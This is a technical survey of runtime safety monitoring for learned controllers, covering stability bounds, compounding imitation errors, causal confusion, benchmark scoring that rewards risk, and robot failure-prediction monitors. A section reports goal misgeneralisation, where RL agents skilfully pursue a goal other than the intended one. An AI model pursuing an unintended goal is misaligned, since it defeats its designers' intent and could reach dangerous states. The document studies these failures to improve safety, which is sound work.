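Control theorists call the general version of this property input-to-state stability. In this setting the "input" is the disturbance to the loop, here the estimation error, and not the camera image. A system has the property if, for any starting state and any errors no larger than E,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(E)

where β shrinks to zero over time, and γ is zero when E is zero and grows with E. In the example above, β is |a − k|ᵗ|x(0)| and γ(E) is kE/(1 − |a − k|). Systems with several variables and curved dynamics can also have this property, although β and γ are usually much harder to find.

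The property holds only if the controller would bring the system back to its target with perfect estimates. To use the bound, an engineer must also know a limit on the errors and have an accurate model of the system's dynamics. If a change in the system raises a from 1.1 to 1.5 while k stays at 0.6, the bound rises from 1.2E to 6E, and the lasting error of 0.5 can now cause a deviation of 3. At a = 1.7, |a − k| is above 1, so the deviation can grow without limit.

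Real machines also have limited power. Suppose the action u cannot exceed 0.05 in size. A deviation greater than 0.5 grows by more than 0.05 in one step, so no permitted action can bring the system back. The lasting error of 0.5, which was harmless before, now slowly pushes the state past this point. After 20 steps the deviation is about 0.72, which is still safe, but at step 29 it passes 1. With this limit on u, the system has input-to-state stability only for small deviations and small errors.

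### How nearness to training data affects the error

Although density is absent from the bound, training data can affect the size of the error E. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied this for systems with known linear dynamics and a learned model that estimates part of the state from camera images. They treat the model as a noisy sensor. If its error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a training state, then

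error at x ≤ error at the training state + S × distance to the training state

For example, if the error at a training state is 0.1 and S is 0.2, the error 2 units away is at most 0.5. The distance is between states, not images. The bound needs only one nearby training point, so a region with one training example can have the same guarantee as a much denser region with a thousand.

This guarantee is only useful if the system stays near its training states, which in turn depends on the size of the errors. Dean and colleagues resolve this by designing the controller so that the two effects together shrink deviations. In the one-number example, suppose the only training state is x = 0, so that |e| is at most e₀ + S|x|. Then

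|x(t+1)| ≤ (|a − k| + kS)|x(t)| + k·e₀

The deviation stays bounded if |a − k| + kS is below 1. With a = 1.1, k = 0.6, S = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, the sum is 0.62 and the long-run deviation is at most about 0.16. If S is 0.9, the sum is 1.04 and the deviation is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded, because errors may grow faster with distance than the controller can correct them.

The method estimates S by sampling many points around each training state. The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not the number of camera pixels. However, the analysis assumes that a fixed function turns each state into an image, so it covers an aircraft at an unfamiliar position on the runway but not the change from day to night.

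### Safety margins

A trajectory can also change without violating the specification, if there is enough margin. In the example with k = 0.6, the next state is sure to be safe as long as

|e| < (1 − 0.5|x|) / 0.6

The tolerable error is 1.67 when the system is at its target but only 0.92 when x is 0.9. The taxiing aircraft also remains on the runway in some states where its position estimate is badly wrong.

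*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to account for such margins when choosing actions. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller may choose only actions that stop this function from falling too quickly towards zero. The measurement-robust version leaves extra room for errors in the state estimate. It can also be used to calculate how much error a learned perception model may have before the safety guarantee is lost. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway.

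A single limit E for all states can be misleading because perception errors often depend on the state. On the runway, for example, the network's estimates are unusually poor near the edge, where the aircraft also has the least margin. According to *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), the errors of vision models can be "wildly biased" and vary with the state. The paper's method uses each estimate to compute a set of states that very probably contains the true one. It then trains a controller and a barrier function together to be safe for the whole set, but this training can fail if the set is too large.

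### Likelihood and safety in cartpole

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares likelihood with safety directly and uses the comparison to argue for a different kind of monitor, which forecasts the system's trajectory.

Their controller was a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. It received the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and pushed the cart left or right. They trained it with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict each action's long-run reward and picks the action with the highest. The system counted as safe if, for 20 steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

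The researchers then changed the gravity, the pole's length or the pole's mass. They based their values on a benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which varies each of these from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it. For each setting, Lin and colleagues ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps and averaged three measures:

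- The reward was the number of steps on which the system stayed within its limits, up to 20.
- The robustness value was the smallest margin during the run, which is positive only if the whole run was safe.
- The log likelihood measured how closely the run resembled runs under the training conditions. It came from a Gaussian kernel density estimate over whole 20-step trajectories.

The likelihood peaked only at the training conditions and dropped sharply in many other settings where the robustness value stayed high. The controller coped well on average with changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and over a particular range of pole lengths. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness value is a better guide to the reward than the likelihood. This is partly true by design, since the reward and the robustness value measure the same limits on the pole and the cart.

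The network received the true state, so the experiment did not test errors in perception. The experiment changed the dynamics, as in the change from a = 1.1 to a = 1.5 above, and this took the system into unfamiliar states. The likelihood was computed from the whole trajectory, so it contained more information about a change in the dynamics than the scores in most runtime monitors do.

### What a 20-step test can show

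Twenty steps is a very short test of cartpole. In the TigerControl software library's version, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 20 steps take 0.4 seconds. A full episode in Gymnasium's widely used version has 500 steps, according to its *Cart Pole* documentation. Liu (2019), in *Simulating the CartPole environment*, found that random pushes kept the system within its limits for an average of 22.25 steps over 10,000 episodes. Packt's *The random CartPole agent* gives a lower informal figure of 12 to 15 steps, but most of the 2,000 coin-flip runs in *The Difficulty of Cartpole* lasted between 10 and 30 steps. A sizeable share of random controllers would therefore probably pass a 20-step test.

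We can roughly check how demanding each setting is with the equation of motion in *cart pole*, another reference page for the problem. Under normal conditions, the greatest starting tilt is 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees. If the pole starts there at rest and nothing pushes the cart, the tilt reaches only about 7 degrees after 20 steps (0.4 seconds), well within the limit of 12. With a pole ten times as long, it reaches about 3 degrees. Low gravity also slows the fall. A 20-step test is therefore a weak test of whether a controller can handle long poles or low gravity.

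High gravity is a harder test, since doubling it takes the same unpushed pole to about 14 degrees. But some failures at high gravity may be unavoidable. At ten times normal gravity, a pole at rest with a tilt of more than 5.3 degrees will fall even if the cart pushes at full force in the right direction. The good results for pole mass may be partly due to physics too, because changing the mass barely changes the task. The mass enters the equation mainly through its ratio to the total mass of cart and pole, and increasing it a hundredfold, from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it, speeds up the fall by only about a quarter.

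The robustness value also does not reflect some of the danger. It is the smaller of two numbers, 12 minus the tilt in degrees and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre. For a cart at the centre, the second number is smaller until the tilt passes 9.6 degrees. A pole at 9 degrees, with three-quarters of its margin gone, therefore gets the same value as an upright one. The cart can travel less than one unit in 0.4 seconds, so it can't reach its limit in this test. Dividing each margin by its limit would have put the two on the same scale.

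Averages can also hide failures. If 95 of 100 runs last 20 steps and the other five fail after ten, the average reward is still 19.5. A sharp fall in likelihood is not very informative either, because its size depends on the kernel's width. Far from the data, halving the width makes the drop in log density about four times as large. It would be more useful to test whether settings with lower likelihood fail more often.

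Lin and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that unusual states do not always cause a failure within 0.4 seconds. The results with forces of up to 160 are better evidence of lasting safety, because that controller kept the pole up for at least 195 steps.

### When should a monitor treat an input as unknown?

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, discuss several definitions of "unknown" for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The strictest counts anything that did not occur in training as unknown. This makes it easier to give guarantees, but it does not allow for generalisation. Other definitions measure similarity to the training data, and they can give different results. For instance, one trajectory may have a familiar shape but lie far from the training data, while another lies close to the data but has an unfamiliar shape. Comparing single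 states rates the second as more similar, although the controller may handle the first more easily.

Another option is to treat two situations as similar if they lead to similar future rewards. This is closer to what a safety monitor needs if the reward reflects safety. However, Haider and colleagues point out that the reward is usually unavailable once the system is in use. They also argue that a monitor should not intervene when the environment has changed only slightly and the controller can still do its job.

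The researchers tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. Under normal conditions, the controller succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, with no safety-critical events. They counted an event as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances.

| Disturbance | Successful episodes | Episodes with a critical event |
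|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 |

Of the 500 disturbed episodes, 198 had a critical event and 302 did not, so an alarm in every disturbed episode would have been unnecessary about 60 per cent of the time. Success at the task is not a reliable sign of safety either. In the 100 episodes with the heavy box, the counts of successes and critical events add up to 112, so at least 12 episodes had both.

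One detector measured the distance from the current state to the training states. Another predicted several future states and measured the error, and the third, called PEDM, did the same with a learned model of the dynamics. All three distinguished disturbed from undisturbed steps well, with an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90. The researchers then judged them by safety, counting an alarm as correct only if it came early enough for a fallback, which stopped moving the arm, to prevent the critical event. On average, the detectors caught 52 to 65 per cent of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 81 to 85 per cent of the others.

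Part of the false-alarm rate may come from the threshold, which the researchers set so that 1 per cent of ordinary steps would trigger an alarm. If an episode has 50 steps and the alarms are independent, about 39 per cent of ordinary episodes will contain at least one. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower. But most false alarms seem to come from the disturbances themselves, which the detectors flagged whether or not they were dangerous.

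The choice of test cases can hide this problem. In their benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro find the altered environments in which a trained controller fails, then test detectors on those. One detector uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting weights, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. Its best score on cartpole was 0.993 out of 1, with a pole four times the normal length. But the benchmark leaves out altered environments in which the controller does not fail, so a detector's score would not fall even if it would raise an alarm in all of them.

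## Why a controller can fail on ordinary inputs

A novelty monitor may also raise no alarm before a failure. In the earlier runway example, the aircraft left the runway in ordinary morning light because the network grossly misread a side marking. A controller can fail even without a large error.

### Small errors that persist

In the previous section's linear system, the state x is unsafe once it passes 1 in either direction. Give its controller a weak response, k = 0.15. Then a − k is 0.95, and a lasting error of size E can push the state as far as 3E. Now suppose the estimate is always wrong by 0.4 in the same direction. Each step adds 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the deviation, while feedback removes 5 per cent of what was already there. Starting from 0,

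x(t) = 1.2(1 − 0.95ᵗ)

so x is 0.48 after 10 steps, 0.77 after 20 and just over 1 after 35.

None of the 35 estimates is worse than the others, and the inputs that produced them may all be ordinary. For example, a network might estimate the position 0.4 too far left in drizzle and 0.4 too far right in sunshine. If the training data contain plenty of both, neither kind of image is unusual and the average error is zero. However, a single trip may take place entirely in drizzle.

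Errors that keep changing direction would do far less harm than errors of the same size that stay in one direction. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) describes this contrast in steering, where uncorrelated noise makes a car weave slightly but a prolonged bias to one side ends in a crash.

A novelty score might still detect the drift itself, since the state moves away from its usual value, but this depends on which states the training data cover. If engineers collected images evenly across the whole safe range, an image taken at x = 0.99 is as ordinary as one taken at x = 0.

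### Compounding errors in imitation

Many controllers learn by imitation. A network is trained on recordings of an expert performing the task, and learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. But the recordings contain only states that the expert reached. After a mistake, the controller may be in a state that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

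Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage that goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

extra cost ≤ εT²

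With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a possible 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the T² in the bound by assuming that the learner never recovers from its first mistake. About 9.5 per cent of runs contain a mistake, and under this assumption those runs lose about half their steps on average. The expected loss is about 4.9 steps per run, nearly 50 times what it would be if each mistake affected only one step.

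The bound improves if training covers the states that the learner itself reaches. If ε is the error rate on those states, then

extra cost ≤ uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 0.1 instead of 10. Ross and colleagues get such training data with a method called DAgger. They let the learner drive, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, add the answers to the training set and retrain, several times over.

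This helps only when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action takes a car over a cliff, u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that interacts with the system while it learns.

### Compounding errors in stable systems

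Stable dynamics might seem to solve the problem, since the effects of old errors then fade. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this is not always enough. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- States and actions are continuous, and the expert follows a smooth rule with no randomness.
- The effects of a disturbance fade exponentially, both when the expert controls the system and when nobody does.
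- The learner has only the expert's demonstrations and does not know the dynamics.
- The learned controller is "simple", which means that its average action varies smoothly with the current state, it has no memory, and any noise it adds follows the same distribution in every state.

They then construct a family of problems in which a learner can achieve a small error, εₙ, on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. But for any learning method that produces a simple controller, the family includes a problem where the cost of running that controller for H steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴεₙ, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

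The proof uses two systems that behave identically on part of the state space, so demonstrations from that part can't identify which system the learner is in. In one setting of the construction, the first system multiplies a deviation in a direction missing from the demonstrations by 1.5 + g at each step, and the second multiplies it by −0.875 + g, where g is the learner's response. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and deviations grow in at least one system whatever the value of g. Taking no action would be stable in both systems, but it would not match the expert in the states the demonstrations cover.

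Simchowitz and colleagues also trained controllers on this construction. During one training run of behavioural cloning, the controller performed worse when it was run, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned controller. Two methods that are not simple in the theorem's sense did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, in which the controller carries out four or eight actions before it measures the state again, avoided the exponential growth. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, also improved on plain cloning.

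The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Compounding is also limited if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path, so the coverage of the training data matters. However, for systems that are unstable without control, the paper constructs problems in which the factor is 2ᴴ and no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it.

Compounding deviations eventually produce unusual states, so a novelty monitor may raise an alarm, but it may be late. Suppose a deviation starts at 0.01 and grows by 5 per cent per step, with failure at 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises its alarm at step 81, and the failure comes at step 95. If the threshold has to be 0.9 because ordinary data reach that far, the alarm comes at step 93, which leaves the fallback controller two steps to act.

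### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned controller can also predict the expert's actions from the wrong part of the input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does.

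The error can have almost no effect on accuracy in the recordings. Suppose a driver brakes for 50 consecutive frames out of every 500. A model that repeats the previous action is wrong on only two of the 500 frames, when the braking starts and when it stops. It is 99.6 per cent accurate, but it would never start braking on its own.

The researchers tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of controllers for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the controllers reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others or never reached it. In Pong, the controllers given the previous action obtained less reward despite having lower error on held-out data.

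De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. The experiment used two networks, only one of which received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out data (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
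| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 for the first network and 2.55 for the second, but the network that predicted less well did better on all three driving measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem in controllers that receive a history of observations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that causally confused controllers have low error on recorded data but perform badly in use.

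A novelty score might have detected the change late or not at all. When a pedestrian steps out, the brake light is off. This frame is ordinary, because the light is always off just before the driver brakes, and the recordings contain such a frame for every time the driver braked. Half a second later the pedestrian is closer and the light is still off, whereas a careful driver would have braked by then. A score over the whole image might miss this, since the light covers only a few pixels. A score that tracked the light and the pedestrian together could detect it, but only after some of the time available for braking had passed.

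To address this problem, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. They then test different subsets in the environment, or ask the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. In the two control tasks, this brought performance close to that of the unconfounded controllers within tens of episodes.

### Learning the wrong goal

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have a related problem, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This happens when a trained agent remains competent in a new environment, but its behaviour fits a different reward from the one it was trained on. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

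Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. To find out whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, they made the wall passable. The agent went through it in all 114 cases.

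The same thing happened in other games:

- In a maze, the training reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.
- In another maze, the training reward was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, over 102 trials.
- In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

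Missing a coin is harmless, so these task failures do not violate a safety specification. Langosco and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach very bad states.

A novelty score would have a fair chance of detecting the red line and the yellow gem, which never appeared in training. The moved coin is harder to detect because the game generates a new level each time, so the scenery always varies, and a coin in an unusual place changes only a small part of the picture. The keys and chests look familiar, and only the number of each is new.

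Even a score that reliably detected the moved coin would predict the agent's behaviour poorly. The researchers found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A coin in the middle of a level is still rare in that training set, so a density score would probably still rank it as unusual, although the agent now usually collects it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level, including places where no training coin had been. A little more variety was not enough in the cheese maze, where the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

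### Ordinary states that are dangerous

Some states are both common in the training data and dangerous. The runway images that Katz and colleagues used were spread evenly over positions up to 11 metres from the centreline. About 9 per cent of those positions are beyond the 10-metre limit and therefore off the runway, yet a likelihood score fitted to such data would be unlikely to rate them as unusual. It also would not flag an aircraft just inside the limit and heading outwards, even when no steering command could keep it on the runway.

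Human driving data contain similar cases. For example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second with equally good brakes, and the driver behind needs half a second to react. The car behind must stay at least 15 metres back to be sure of stopping in time. If many drivers in the recordings follow at 10 metres, a cloned controller will learn to do the same. Its inputs and actions then match the training data closely, but if the car in front brakes hard, the controller can no longer prevent a collision by braking. The safe action was to drop back earlier, which the recordings rarely showed.

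The objective can also reward risk directly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. A car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Under one version of the rules, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for either running a red light or driving too slowly.

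Suppose a car can pass a hazard slowly and safely, with one penalty for slowness, or at normal speed with probability p of hitting another vehicle. If it completes the route either way, the slow choice scores 70 and the fast one averages 100(1 − 0.4p). The fast choice has the higher average whenever p is below 75 per cent, or below 60 per cent if the hazard is a pedestrian. A controller trained to maximise this score would learn to accept a high risk of collision in ordinary traffic. The benchmark's other set of rules measures slow driving separately, which removes this incentive. The same model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the first set and 73.86 under the second.

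### Accuracy on recorded driving

An open-loop evaluation runs a model on recorded data, so its actions don't affect what it sees next, and compares its output with what the expert did. A closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive. Recorded data come from ordinary driving, so comparing a model's results on the two evaluations shows how far good performance on ordinary inputs carries over to the whole system.

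In an early systematic comparison, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in CARLA, saved each at several stages of training, and measured its steering error on recordings and its success in 25 trips through town. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. They had excluded the half with the largest errors, which tends to lower a correlation, but a developer choosing among good models also sees only a narrow range of errors. Two of the models had the same error of 0.0066 in that town but completed 4 per cent and 56 per cent of their trips.

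Changing the test data improved the correlation more than changing the error formula. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which resemble what a car sees when it has strayed from its path. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error raised it to 0.61. Adding up errors over successive steps, which should have detected a lasting bias, did not improve it.

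That study tested simple steering networks in two small simulated towns. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in CARLA with more towns, longer routes and more kinds of infraction, and found an even weaker relation. They note that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average error is a poor measure of performance in the rare moments that matter. They therefore ran each network several times with random parts switched off, and gave more weight to errors on inputs where the outputs varied more. This improved the correlation by over 13 per cent in simulation, and by more on a small remote-controlled car. So a model's uncertainty about an input gives some information about failures, but their measure also needs the expert's correct action for every input, which a monitor on the road does not have.

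Recent end-to-end models, which plan a path directly from sensor data, show the same mismatch. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic scenes, VAD had the smallest average open-loop error, 0.89 metres, but UniAD had the best driving score. The model with the largest open-loop error did also have the worst driving score. Wang and colleagues list seven models under a different protocol. Among these, UniAD has the smallest open-loop error, 0.73, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt has an error of 0.92 and the best score, 65.89.

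Newer open-loop scores track closed-loop performance much better. NAVSIM, another benchmark, scores a model's planned path for the next four seconds on collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress, while other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this combined score and the Bench2Drive driving score. The correlation is strong, but the sample is small and the researchers assembled it from published tables.

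The individual parts of the combined score are less reassuring for safety. Progress along the route correlated at 0.83 with the driving score, but collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored close to the maximum on it. The SafeDrive model ranked first on every safety measure and third on the combined score, but only fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slowness, but that explanation is doubtful because they took these driving scores from the version of the rules that measures slowness separately.

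A component's accuracy predicts driving performance best when little else in the system changes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors in the same driving system and found that all the standard accuracy measures correlated highly with driving performance. Only the detector changed between tests, so differences in driving came mainly from the detectors.

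The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. A second survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that these tests often penalise valid actions that differ from the expert's, and that closed-loop results depend on the simulator and the low-level controller as well as the model. Simulated driving is therefore also an imperfect measure of safety.

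### Are these failures really distribution shift?

Arguably, many of these inputs were not ordinary. De Haan and colleagues treat causal confusion as a consequence of distribution shift, because the learner's own actions change which states it meets. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as an out-of-distribution failure. On this view, one should compare whole situations, including their history and causes, rather than judge single inputs.

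The reply is correct for several of the cases, but in each one the finer definition refers to something that a monitor may not be able to check while the system runs.

| Failure | What would count as unusual | What the monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error of 0.4 | Many errors in a row with the same sign | The true state |
| Compounding errors | States that the expert never reached | A good model of the expert's states, and enough time after the drift begins |
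| Brake light | A light that is off when the expert would be braking | The expert's action |
| Moved coin | A coin away from the end of the level | Knowledge that the coin's position matters |
| Following too closely | Nothing, if the recorded drivers did the same | A prediction of what happens if the car in front brakes |

Comparing whole histories does not solve this problem, because long histories hardly ever repeat. If each frame were one of only ten kinds, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 frames, and almost every safe trip would produce a new one. A monitor would then need a rule for which differences between histories matter, and that rule would depend on the controller and the dynamics.

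An even stricter definition could count a situation as familiar only if the controller handles it safely. Every failure would then be out of distribution by definition, and nobody could tell whether a situation was familiar until the trajectory had ended.

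## Predicting failure from a robot policy's own signals

Besides the scene, a monitor can examine the features the controller extracts from it, the actions the controller plans, and how those plans change over time. Researchers have tested such signals mainly on robots that push, stack and fold objects. The tests record the monitor's score and the outcome of each attempt, so they directly measure how well novelty predicts failure and how much the other signals improve the prediction.

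### Policies that sample their plans

Many recent manipulation policies are generative models that learn by imitation. Each time it plans, the policy takes the latest camera images and uses diffusion or flow matching to sample a short plan of actions from a learned distribution. Flow matching is related to diffusion and follows a learned velocity field from random noise to a sample. In the tests below, most plans cover 8 or 16 steps, and the robot carries out the first 4 or 8 before planning again. A rollout is one attempt at a task, which ends in success or failure.

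The policy's encoder compresses the images into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the policy generates its plan. Training tends to make the encoder drop details that the policy doesn't need, such as the dry grass in the earlier runway example. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that a novelty score worked significantly better on embeddings than on raw images.

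### FAIL-Detect: a novelty score with a calibrated threshold

FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) takes the embedding as its input. A flow-matching model learns to turn standard normal noise into embeddings like those in successful rollouts. During operation, the monitor runs this model backwards from the current embedding to get a noise vector z, and uses ‖z‖² as the score. An unusual embedding should map to a point far from the centre of the noise distribution and so get a high score. The score corresponds to the first term of a normalising flow's log density, without the correction for how much the model stretches space.

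The threshold comes from conformal prediction and varies over the rollout, since scores can rise and fall in the course of a normal task. Let ηᵢ(t) be the score of successful rollout i at time t. The calibration has four steps:

1. Average the scores over one part of the successful rollouts to get a typical curve, μ(t).
2. For each remaining rollout, find the largest value of |ηᵢ(t) − μ(t)| / s(t), where s(t) sets how the width of the band varies over time.
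3. Choose k so that only a share δ of these largest deviations exceeds it.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when the score passes μ(t) + k·s(t).

A simpler version takes the highest score in each of M successful rollouts and sets one constant threshold at the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest. With M = 50 and δ = 0.1, that is the 46th smallest. If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8 per cent.

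The guarantee is weak when there are few calibration rollouts. With ten, the number used in the real-robot tests below, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of 5 per cent or less takes at least 19 rollouts.

### What successful rollouts leave out

The bound covers false alarms on successful rollouts like those in the calibration set. It does not limit missed failures, because it is calculated without any failed rollouts. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that guaranteeing failure detection would also require data from failed rollouts.

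The bound also doesn't cover successes in harmless new conditions. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Close Box, a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms have 24 seconds to close a box's three lids. The researchers calibrated several monitors on 50 successful rollouts and set each threshold at the 95th percentile. When they then changed the size of the box beyond the range in the training data, the policy's success rate fell from 91 to 41 per cent.

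Three of the monitors used only novelty, measured as the distance between the current embedding and those in the calibration rollouts. The embeddings came from either the policy's own encoder or one of two general-purpose image networks. With boxes of familiar sizes, these monitors raised false alarms in 2 to 5 per cent of successful rollouts, as intended. With unfamiliar sizes, they flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. The version with the policy's encoder raised its alarm an average of 1.6 seconds into the failed rollouts, but it was responding only to the unfamiliar box, not predicting failure.

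A calibrated novelty monitor can meet its stated false-alarm rate in validation but still raise an alarm on every rollout after a harmless change, unless it adapts its threshold as conditions change.

### How well novelty alone predicts failure

Römer and colleagues tested seven monitors on five tasks. They counted a rollout as failed if the robot did not complete the task within a set number of steps. In the three simulated tasks, they ran some rollouts in ordinary scenes and others with altered objects or target positions.

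| Simulated task | Ordinary rollouts | Successful | Altered rollouts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | 100 | 89% | 300 | 57% |
| Placing a block in a target area | 200 | 60% | 600 | 36% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | 150 | 40% | 150 | 29% |

About 40 per cent of the ordinary rollouts failed and about 41 per cent of the altered ones succeeded. A perfect detector of altered scenes would have caught about 77 per cent of all failures, but also raised an alarm in about 62 per cent of all successes. A novelty score computed throughout the rollout can do better, because a failing robot may drift into unusual states even when the scene is ordinary.

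In the other two tasks, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. Each of these tasks had 10 calibration rollouts and 20 test rollouts, compared with 50 calibration rollouts for each simulated task. The next table gives averages over all five tasks. Detection time is when the monitor first flagged a failed rollout, as a share of the maximum rollout length.

| Monitor | Signal | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
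|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster | Novelty | 99% | 76% | 0.09 |
| FAIL-Detect's score | Novelty | 55% | 16% | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation | Novelty | 89% | 55% | 0.18 |
| STAC | Change between plans | 52% | 17% | 0.42 |
| Action entropy | Spread of plans | 92% | 44% | 0.25 |
| FIPER | Novelty and spread | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

The nearest-cluster monitor groups the embeddings from successful rollouts into 64 clusters and measures how far a new embedding is from the closest cluster. It flagged nearly everything, so it caught nearly every failure. In the chair task, it flagged all 20 rollouts at the start.

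Novelty scores did well on some tasks. In the block-placing task, the nearest-cluster monitor caught every failure but also raised false alarms on 49 per cent of successes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 75 per cent, the highest of any monitor. FAIL-Detect's score, which Römer and colleagues reimplemented, had the highest balanced accuracy in sorting, at 67 per cent. In the chair task, the same score caught every failure with false alarms on 17 per cent of successes. In some of the chair failures, the chair turned sideways as the robot pushed it, which probably also made the images unusual.

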